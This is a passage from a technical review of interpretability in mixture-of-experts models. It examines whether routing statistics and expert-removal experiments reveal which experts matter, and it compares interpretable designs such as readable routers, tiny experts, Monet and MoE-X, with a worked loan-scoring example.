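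They tested each statistic on five layers from each of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for a total of 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic. Each combination was tested at 200 token positions in Wikipedia text. At each position, they used the statistic to rank the experts that had run, zeroed the highest-ranked one and recorded how much the loss on the next token rose. They then did the same with the lowest-ranked one. If the statistic is a good guide, zeroing the highest-ranked expert should usually raise the loss more.

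The study reported the result as Cohen's d, the average difference between the two increases divided by the standard deviation of the differences. All 60 values were below 0.23. If the differences followed a bell curve, a d of 0.23 would mean that the higher-ranked expert mattered more at about 59 percent of positions, compared with 50 percent by chance. None of the 60 results passed both significance tests after correction for the number of comparisons.

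This is good evidence that the four statistics are poor guides to single tokens, but weaker evidence that they carry no information. With 200 positions and such a strict threshold, the test would miss a true effect of 0.2 more than half the time. Of the 60 published effects, 44 are positive, including all six that reach the ordinary 5 percent level. The 60 tests aren't independent, so this proves little, but the pattern looks more like a very weak relationship than none.

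Engmann and colleagues then ranked the experts by the gate weight that the router gave them at the token itself. This predicted importance in only one of 15 layers, the last layer of OLMoE, where d was 0.231. They treat this result as proof that their method can detect a real effect, although it fails their own stated rule that a result counts as noise if their two significance tests disagree. The t-test gives p = 0.0013, well under the corrected threshold of 0.01, while the Wilcoxon test, which depends less on extreme values, gives p = 0.019. They rejected a similar result for Qwen1.5-MoE, with a d of 0.222, for the same reason. The gate weight therefore differs less clearly from the other statistics than they suggest.

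The audit compares only experts that the router had already selected, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that sending tokens to random experts ruins a model's predictions.

### How much a layer can lose

The results are weak partly because removing an expert rarely has much effect. Engmann and colleagues removed the selected experts in OLMoE one after another, starting with the one with the highest gate weight, in one layer at a time. The table gives the average increase in loss, in nats, over 500 token positions.

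| Experts removed, of 8 | First layer | Tenth layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

In the five layers tested among the first ten, removing seven experts raised the loss by at most 0.083 nats, which increased perplexity by less than 9 percent. In the last layer, removing seven experts raised the loss by 0.431 nats and perplexity by about 54 percent.

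Even there, a few tokens account for most of the increase in loss. The median increase was below 0.02 nats in every layer tested, but in the last layer the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats for one token in twenty, so the probability of the correct next token fell to a fourteenth of its former value or less. An average over ordinary text can therefore make an expert look redundant even when a few predictions depend heavily on it.

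A model that tolerates losing experts in one layer may not tolerate losing them in every layer, since small losses in single layers can evidently build up. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* reports that running two experts instead of eight in every layer of OLMoE raised perplexity from 10.9 to 55.7. The experiment kept the two highest-ranked experts, whereas the audit had removed the highest-ranked ones first.

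Redundancy also depends on training. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* measured how much silencing single experts hurt small models trained on fresh or repeated text. Repeating the text 32 times multiplied the damage by 1.1 in models with 16 experts and by 2.3 in models with 128 smaller experts.

### Six families of experts in Command A+

Even if removing a single expert rarely matters, removing a group might. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria tested this in Command A+ in June 2026. They used routing counts to pick a family of 16 experts most associated with each of six kinds of text (Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning). They fixed the families and their supposed roles before removing anything, so they couldn't adjust the hypotheses to the results. They then barred the model from using each family in turn and measured the loss on all six kinds of text and on English.

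A family of experts counted as a module if it met two conditions. First, barring the family had to hurt its own kind of text more than barring 16 random experts did, by a margin based on about ten random draws. Second, barring it could affect any other kind of text in the same category (languages or skills) at most a third as much as its own. A stricter version required both conditions to hold even at the unfavourable ends of the 95 percent confidence intervals.

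| Family | Increase in loss on its own text | Random-expert threshold | Largest effect elsewhere | Simple rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | pass | pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | pass, by 0.002 | fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | fail | fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | pass | fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | fail, by 0.009 | fail |
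| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | not reported | fail | fail |

Arabic is the one clear success. Its perplexity rose about sixfold, and because the router could choose replacements, the increase measures the loss that the other 112 experts couldn't offset. Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic stands out because a router can easily recognise its distinct script and vocabulary. They got almost the same result, 1.81 nats, in the version of the model with uncompressed weights.

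The other conclusions depend on how the damage is measured. The Spanish family looked like a module on one collection of translated passages, but on Wikipedia articles, barring it also hurt Arabic. Without compression, the Spanish family narrowly failed even the simple rule. The Spanish and Arabic families share 2 of their 16 experts, which may or may not explain the harm to Arabic.

Barring the family of mathematics experts raised the model's loss on correct solutions to mathematics problems but barely changed its loss on general reasoning. When the model had to solve the problems itself, accuracy fell by 16 points in mathematics and 11 points on general questions, so by this measure the experts did not look specific to mathematics. With the code family barred, the model solved as many programming problems as before, but its loss rose by 1.29 nats on the text of those problems and by 0.62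 nats on mathematics text.

Some of these reversals may be due to chance. The mathematics accuracy test had only 25 problems, so a 16-point change is four answers, and the programming test had 60. Failing the strict rule also doesn't show that a family has several functions. Removing the mathematics family did 22 percent as much damage to other text as to its own, compared with 24 percent for the Arabic family. It failed because the measurements were too imprecise to rule out a larger ratio. With a larger sample, it might qualify as a second module.

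The study could also miss modules because of how it defines a family. It bars the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, which removes 512 separate networks. If the model had a Spanish module with different expert numbers in different layers, this test would remove only part of it, along with many unrelated experts. A better test would choose separately for each layer which experts to bar.

Salomone and colleagues checked their method by running their routing analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where earlier work had reported separate experts for languages and tasks. The top experts for two languages overlapped by 0.60 on average, compared with 0.19 for a language and a task. In Command A+, the overlap was 0.49 for pairs of languages and 0.40 for a language and a skill. The method can therefore find separate groups in routing counts. But they did not remove any experts in this check, so it doesn't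 show whether the barring test would detect a module in Qwen3.

Heavy use was also a poor sign that an expert was important. When Salomone and colleagues blocked up to 32 of the experts used most widely across all kinds of text, accuracy on general questions fell by only about 11 points, with no sudden drop.

### Removing experts from very large models

Experiments on much larger models are evidence against generalizing Engmann and colleagues' conclusion that methods for shrinking a model succeed because early layers are so redundant that it hardly matters which experts are deleted. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) deleted half of the experts from two models, one with 480 billion parameters and the other with about a trillion, using three different statistics to choose them. Their own statistic, REAP, is an expert's gate weight times its output size, averaged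 over the tokens for which it runs. Scores are averages over programming tests.

| Experts deleted | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 63.1% |
| Half, those that run least often | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| Half, those with the smallest outputs | 58.0% | 48.7% |
| Half, those with the lowest REAP score | 61.9% | 62.4% |

The choice of statistic determines whether the model still works after experts are removed, so observed statistics do carry some information about which experts a model can lose. This is compatible with the audit's weak results, because a tendency too slight to see at single tokens can have a large effect when it is used to choose thousands of deletions at once.

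The effect of deleting experts also depends on the text used to collect the statistics. Lasby and colleagues found that models lost most or all of their programming ability when the deletions were based on general web text rather than code. Ali and colleagues deleted half of OLMoE's experts using statistics from school mathematics problems, and the model kept 97 percent of its score on such problems (44.3 against 45.5 percent). In *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, another version of OLMoE lost half of its experts using statistics from general web text and solved no school mathematics problems. The versions and selection rules differ, but the contrast suggests that a skill depends on a limited subset of experts, and that many of them can be identified from routing and output statistics. These experts may serve other skills too, so the results do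 not show that they form a module.

A few experts matter far more than the others. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found them by looking for extreme values in the experts' outputs. They identified ten among the 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1. Skipping those ten cut the model's average score on five reasoning, science and programming tests from 75.6 to 1.8 percent, while skipping ten randomly chosen experts left it at 75.5 percent.

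These "super experts" activate strongly on the first token of a text and produce a few extremely large values in its hidden state. By default, later tokens direct much of their attention to that first token, a pattern that collapses without the super experts. An investigator who removed one and tested only mathematics might label it a mathematics expert, when it supports the attention mechanism for every subject. Measuring only perplexity would understate the damage, since in DeepSeek-R1 it rose only from 3.3 to 5.2 while the test scores fell almost to zero.

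Super experts may also explain why how often an expert runs is sometimes a poor guide to its importance, because an expert that runs mainly on first tokens runs rarely. Ali and colleagues traced the failure of this criterion in DeepSeek-V2-Lite to a single super expert. Su and colleagues report that the model has two super experts, in layers 3 and 4. The audit tested neither layer.

### Functions that removal can miss

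When two experts can supply the same fact, removing one at a time makes both look unimportant. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) notes that the standard scores for choosing which experts to delete rate each expert alone, so they have the same problem.

Removing an expert also affects later layers, because the changed hidden state can lead their routers to choose different experts. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped experts in two models while the models answered multiple-choice questions. Swapping two or three experts at once often had a different effect from the sum of the single swaps. Adding up the single effects identified only 69 percent of the five most influential combinations in one model and 77 percent in the other. When the researchers held the later layers' expert choices fixed,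 the average effect kept more than 90 percent of its size, so most of the influence didn't depend on later rerouting.

These complications may explain why tests of single experts give mixed results. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that zeroing one expert cut the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6 to 3.9 percent. Athmaram and colleagues had made a model write digits by forcing tokens onto the path for clock times. But when they removed one expert that the router had chosen without forcing, they found no reliable loss specific to a concept. They suspect that the model compensates for the missing expert. For clock times, the model also gave the answer a probability of 99.98 percent, which left little room for a drop.

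A function may depend on neurons spread across many experts. Zhou and colleagues silenced the neurons that contribute most to a given kind of text and found that the models rely on them. These neurons belong to many mixed experts, so removing whole experts would take out some of them along with many neurons that do other work.

The audit doesn't cover models that run a single expert per token. In a switch layer without a shared expert, zeroing that expert removes the layer's entire feed-forward output, while barring it replaces that output with another expert's. No other expert runs alongside it to compensate, so gate weights or usage counts might predict importance better there. Engmann and colleagues leave this open. Lasby and colleagues include Llama-4-Scout, which runs one of 16 routed experts and a shared one, but they delete experts to save memory and don't test individual tokens.

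### The parallel with attention weights

Researchers have had a similar argument about attention weights, which set how much a model draws on each word of its input. Many papers had presented these weights as explanations of the model's output, but Jain and Wallace objected in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). According to Engmann and colleagues, Jain and Wallace showed that the weights don't predict how perturbing the corresponding inputs changes the output. They also found that very different weights could lead to nearly the same prediction.

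In *Attention is not not Explanation*, published the same year, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had picked the alternative weights separately for each input, whereas a model has to use one trained rule for every input. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

For most tokens, Yoon and colleagues found other routes that gave the next token almost the same probability, so the route taken is rarely the only one that would have worked. But they sampled the alternatives token by token, and finding a second route doesn't show that the experts on the first did nothing. Zeroing those experts directly tests whether they affected the prediction.

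A sparse router gives most experts a weight of exactly zero, whereas attention usually gives every available word at least a little weight. If an accurate log shows that an expert never ran during a prompt and its answer, zeroing that expert's output would not have changed the answer. The log can therefore rule experts out with certainty, but it is a poor guide to which of the others mattered.

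## Models built so that the assignment can be read as an explanation

A reader can learn more from a log of which experts ran if each expert is simple enough to understand and only one runs for each input. Researchers have built such models for tables and time series. With the most readable ones, a reader can see exactly how each prediction was made, and on some tasks these models are as accurate as a neural network. Language models built for readability have some experts whose function a person can name, but they make far too many assignments per answer for a reader to use them to explain the answer.

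### One simple expert for each row

*Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail, Arik and colleagues, 2022) describes a model whose router, called the assignment module, sends each row of a table or stretch of a time series to a single expert. The experts are usually linear regressions, which add up the columns with fixed weights, or soft decision trees, small trees whose branches can be adjusted gradually during training. Training penalises leaving experts unused but doesn't require equal loads, and it pushes the experts' predictions apart so that they specialise. The experts are then frozen, and only the assignment module is trained.

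In one version the assignment module is a linear model, so a person can read both the expert and the reason for choosing it. In another the module is a neural network, and only the experts are readable. A hierarchical version adds a pretrained conventional neural network and first routes each row either to that network or to a readable expert. The designer can control how many rows get a readable prediction by adjusting a penalty on using the pretrained network.

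### A loan decision written out

Suppose a lender's model has two linear experts and approves any application that scores at least 100. Income and debt are in thousands of dollars.

- Rule: applicants with less than three years of credit history go to expert A, and all others go to expert B.
- Expert A: score = 5 × income − 8 × debt
- Expert B: score = 4 × income − 3 × debt

An applicant earns 40, owes 15 and has two years of credit history. The full explanation is that two years is less than three, so expert A scored the application, and 5 × 40 − 8 × 15 = 80, which is below 100. An income of 44 or a debt of 12.5 would have been enough to reach 100. Another year of credit history would also have been enough, because expert B would have given a score of 4 × 40 − 3 × 15 = 115.

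If the lender replaces the rule with a neural network that reads every column of the application, the log still shows that expert A ran, and its arithmetic is still correct. But nobody can read off why the applicant went to expert A, and that assignment decided the outcome, since expert B would have approved the loan. The advice about income and debt is no longer certain either, because changing either number might move the applicant to the other expert. The lender could rerun the model to check one change, but would learn only about that change. The network might also be using the applicant's postcode, which neither expert's formula would show.

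### What a readable assignment costs

A readable assigner can greatly reduce accuracy. Ismail and colleagues tested their designs with 20 readable experts on sales data from the retail chain Rossmann, which has 30 columns. The table gives the root-mean-square error, where lower is better.

| Model | Assigner | Rows predicted by readable experts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear regression | none | 100% | 1,499 |
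| Linear experts | linear | 100% | 1,299 |
| Soft-tree experts | linear | 100% | 821 |
| Linear experts | neural | 100% | 671 |
| Soft-tree experts | neural | 100% | 548 |
| Soft trees plus a neural network | linear | 40% | 487 |
| Soft trees plus a neural network | neural | 43% | 452 |
| Neural network alone | none | 0% | 458 |

With linear experts, making the assigner readable nearly doubled the error. Much of the task's difficulty evidently lies in deciding which formula applies to which row, and readers can't see how that decision is made when the assigner is a neural network.

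Ismail and colleagues say that readable experts can handle about 40 percent of the rows with almost no loss of accuracy. In the table, this holds for the version with a neural assigner. With a linear assigner, giving 40 percent of the rows to soft trees made the error 6 percent higher than the neural network's. Linear experts with a linear assigner could handle 18 percent of the rows with no loss of accuracy.

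On other data, readability reduced accuracy little or not at all. The fully readable version matched or slightly beat a neural network at detecting credit fraud, breast cancer and customers about to leave a telephone company. Its error was 1.4 percent higher when predicting credit scores. The comparison figures come from earlier publications, so such small differences mean little. A linear assigner also did about as well as a neural one on most forecasting tasks, but some of these tasks were nearly linear. On one set of hourly readings, a single linear regression beat all four neural networks.

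Ismail and colleagues print one complete model, which predicts electricity use from the last three readings with two experts. Writing x₁ for the latest reading and x₃ for the oldest, the experts are

expert 1: −0.049x₁ − 0.29x₂ + 1.17x₃

expert 2: −0.081x₁ − 0.23x₂ + 1.13x₃

If all three readings are 1, the two experts predict 0.831 and 0.819, so a reader can follow the assignment exactly and find that the choice of expert hardly changes the prediction. The assignment rule also uses each expert's recent errors, and a larger error counts in favour of choosing that expert, which looks backwards. This may be harmless, since two such similar experts make similar errors, but a reader could not have seen it in a neural assigner.

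Ismail and colleagues also ran a user study with 15 participants and 77 samples. Participants saw a sales prediction with an explanation and judged whether a change to the input would raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged. They were right 69 percent of the time with explanations from a readable mixture and 42 percent with SHAP explanations of a neural network, which estimate how much each input contributed to its prediction. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. The explanations described different models, though, so part of the gain may come from the mixture being simpler. The mixture in the study had a linear assigner, and both models of that kind in the table had errors at least 79 percent above the neural network's.

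### Rules taken from an image classifier

Images have no columns such as income or debt, so a readable expert needs other inputs. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, obtained them from an existing neural network. Their method, "route, interpret, repeat", works as follows:

1. Use the trained network's internal vectors to predict named concepts, such as whether a bird has grey legs.
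2. Train a selector that decides which images the first expert should handle. The expert classifies those images with a logical rule over the concepts.
3. Train a new network on the part of the original's behaviour that the expert doesn't explain, and repeat step 2 with that network and a new expert.
4. Stop when the experts cover at least 90 percent of the images or the remaining network's accuracy falls below 70 percent.

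In seven tests on birds, other animals, skin lesions and chest X-rays, the experts scored 1 to 4 points below the original network. This comparison favors the experts because it leaves out the images that no expert accepted, which tend to be the hardest. When Ghosh and colleagues included the final network, which handles those images, the whole system scored 2 to 5 points below the original.

The rules helped Ghosh and colleagues repair a classifier that had learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds partly by the background. It identified 96 percent of waterbirds on water but only 67 percent of those on land. The rule for one misclassified waterbird included the concept "forest". After they retrained the network to ignore backgrounds, the new rules they extracted contained no background concepts, and accuracy was about 90 percent in both settings.

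The selectors are neural networks, so this method has the same gap as the second loan model, though the gap is narrower because the selectors read only the named concepts. But another network predicts those concepts, and Ghosh and colleagues kept any concept that it predicted with a validation score of about 70 percent. A clear rule can therefore depend on a wrongly predicted concept, such as grey legs on a bird that doesn't have them.

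### Several kinds of simple expert

A readable expert may suit only some parts of a dataset, so Chatterjee, Dey and Bose (2026) combined three kinds of expert in *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning*. Decision trees apply yes-or-no tests to single columns. Linear support vector machines separate classes with a straight boundary, and quadratic discriminant analysis uses the spread of each class to draw a curved one. A linear router weights the experts.

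Chatterjee and colleagues compared the framework with a mixture of decision trees on eight real datasets, ranging from 150 iris flowers to 45,222 census records. With trees three levels deep, using several kinds of expert raised or lowered accuracy by at most about two points. A random forest, which combines many trees and is hard to read, was 7 points more accurate on sonar signals and 5 points more accurate on wines, but about 5 points less accurate on the census data. When one expert handled more than 90 percent of a dataset, they also trained that expert alone and reported the better of the two results, which favours their method.

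The framework reports one expert for each row, but its prediction blends all three. Suppose a tree, a linear expert and a quadratic expert have weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and estimate a loan applicant's probability of repayment at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The blend is 0.24 + 0.105 + 0.05 = 0.395, so the model predicts default. The log would show only the tree, which predicted repayment. A faithful explanation can still be written down, but it has to include all three experts and their weights.

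### Language models with very small experts

In a language model, the router reads a hidden state whose entries have no names, and the experts are neural networks. Herbst and colleagues argue that ordinary experts can already be read as modules, but others have changed the architecture to make experts easier to read.

One approach is to make each expert tiny. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak examined the models from their routing comparison, which have 1,024 one-unit experts in each of eight layers. Each expert measures the hidden state along one direction and adds a multiple of one fixed vector. That vector can be translated into the words it makes more likely. One expert promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another promotes the names of European capitals.

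Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected the top ten words for all 8,192 experts and found that about 15 percent of the experts had words from a single category. Another 65 percent were moderately polysemantic, and most of the rest collected very common words and fragments or turned one kind of word into another. This count contradicts their claim that the experts are "monosemantic by construction" and shows that a single direction, though mathematically simple, can stand for several things.

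The similarity router, or geometric router, chose largely different experts for the word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". The reported overlap of 14.3 percent corresponds to two routes of four experts each that share one expert, out of seven different experts in total. Two sentences about river banks might also have produced different routes, and without that comparison the example doesn't show how much of the change came from the word's meaning.

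Interventions give better evidence that some of the labels are right. Blocking an expert for time words cut the probability of those words by 34 percent on relevant prompts, and blocking an expert for places cut the probability of place words by 23 percent. Rewriting the place expert's output vector lowered the probability of place words by 46 percent and had no effect on unrelated prompts. Blocking experts for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. Blocking random experts had no effect either, but this is a weak control because an expert picked at random from 1,024 was probably inactive. A fairer test would block another active expert.

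Ternovtsii and Bilak also pushed tokens towards the time expert, which raised the probability of time words by a median of 321 percent over 44 prompts. Similar steering worked with an ordinary linear router, so control doesn't depend on the geometric design. With the geometric design, though, a researcher can find an expert from its position without first running text through the model. The evidence comes only from small models trained on Wikipedia text. The geometric router's perplexity was about 4 percent higher than a standard router's.

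### Monet and its 262,144 experts

Using more experts might make each one more specialized. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) found this in image classifiers, where removing an expert affected fewer classes as the number of experts grew. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) used far more experts in language models. In one version, each layer has 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and any first half can combine with any second half to form one of 512² = 262,144 experts. Storage grows only with the number of halves. However, the model computes every half for every token, so it loses the saving in arithmetic that sparse routing usually provides.

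Park and colleagues trained models with up to 4.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The better version of Monet scored 0.6 to 1.0 points below dense models of similar total size, averaged over eight tests. The gap reached 1.7 points for the largest model when the prompt included five worked examples.

The strongest evidence that the experts have separate functions comes from a 1.4-billion-parameter version trained on code. Park and colleagues removed the experts associated with one programming language at a time and measured how often the model solved a problem in at least one of 100 attempts.

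| Language removed | Change in that language, in points | Average change in five others |
|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 |
| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| Lua | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| C++ | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 |

Five of these six groups would meet the limit that Salomone and colleagues set for Command A+, which allows at most a third as much damage elsewhere. JavaScript would just miss it. The tests differ in other ways, and the table includes no comparison with random experts, but the damage is clearly concentrated.

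Labels for individual experts are less reliable. Park and colleagues label one expert "Bay Areas" and contrast it with another that responds to "Bay" in "Bayesian". But seven of the ten tokens they list for the first expert are "Water", mostly in the names of water authorities, including those of El Paso and Portland, so "Local public bodies" might be a better label.

### Choosing experts with few active neurons

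Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, tried to make the neurons inside the experts readable. Their model, MoE-X, uses the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, so that most neurons are silent for a given token. Its router then prefers the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. It estimates that number as

active neurons ≈ D · Φ(μ/σ)

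where D is the number of neurons in the expert, μ and σ are the estimated mean and standard deviation of their inputs for this token, and Φ is the share of a normal distribution below the given value. In an expert with 2,048 neurons, a ratio of 0 predicts 1,024 active neurons and a ratio of −1 predicts about 325, so the router would prefer the second case.

Yang and colleagues trained small models on records of chess games, where the board provides a known set of facts to look for. They scored how well the facts could be reconstructed from individual neurons:

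| Model | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| Dense | 0.608 |
| Monet, better version | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture | 0.734 |
| Ordinary mixture with the new router | 0.740 |
| Ordinary mixture with ReLU | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 0.840 |

Nearly all of the improvement over an ordinary mixture came from ReLU, while the router contributed about 0.01. The router's choices reveal little about a token's subject because they depend on how many neurons an expert is likely to use. Monet's low score conflicts with its developers' claims, but a rival group measured it, and only on chess.

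MoE-X lost little accuracy on ordinary web text. Compared with an ordinary mixture, its perplexity was 6 percent higher at 180 million active parameters and 4 percent lower at 555 million.

### Modules with names chosen in advance

Researchers name the experts in these language models after training, but AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) chose the names first in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*. They split the layers of an already trained language model into four experts, which their university, EPFL, lists as language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. They then trained the model further, in stages, to teach each expert its role.

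Removing an expert substantially lowered scores on tests that need its speciality, and users can steer the model by favouring particular experts. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that the model matches or beats comparable models on mathematics and reasoning tests. AlKhamissi (2026) adds on the project page that removing the least relevant expert, such as the social one for mathematics, improves results further. For some tests, these figures are the best result from removing at most one expert, so part of the gain may come from choosing the best-scoring version after testing.

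An expert named in advance may not do what its name suggests, so the researchers checked the experts with tests that neuroscientists use to locate functions in the brain. Most of the tests identified the intended expert. The test for reasoning about other people's thoughts did not identify units in the social expert, perhaps because it used too little data. Even if all the names were correct, each answer would still involve a long series of assignments, because the model has four experts in each layer.

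### When an assignment explains a decision

An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the prediction. An assignment can provide a faithful explanation when a person can read both the chosen expert and the rule that chose it, and has only one choice to follow. The models differ in which of these conditions they meet.

| Model | Readable experts | Readable assigner | Assignments |
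|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail and colleagues, linear assigner | yes | yes | one per row |
| Ismail and colleagues, neural assigner | yes | no | one per row |
| Ghosh and colleagues | yes, given the concepts | no | a short series per image |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | yes | yes | none, all experts contribute |
| Geometric router | some | partly | at least eight per token |
| Monet | some | no | many per token |
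| MoE-X | some neurons | yes, but not by subject | one or more per token |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | named, but still neural networks | no | one in each layer per token |

Only the first model meets all three conditions, and even its assignment rule gets harder to read as it grows. With 30 columns and 20 experts, a linear assigner has at least 600 weights. To explain one assignment, a reader has to compare the winning expert's 30 weights with the runner-up's, which is manageable but much harder than checking whether a credit history is shorter than three years. Adding experts improved accuracy on the retail data up to a point, but each one made the rule longer.

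A faithful explanation can also describe a bad rule. The first loan model's explanation is complete, but it doesn't show why the threshold is three years or why expert A counts debt so heavily. The lender would have to justify those choices separately, from the data or from its own policy.

A language model could also assign a whole question to one expert by a simple rule, such as sending anything that contains code to a programming expert. Anyone reading the log could then see exactly why that expert received the question. But the expert would still be a large neural network, and it would be as hard as before to tell how it arrived at its answer.
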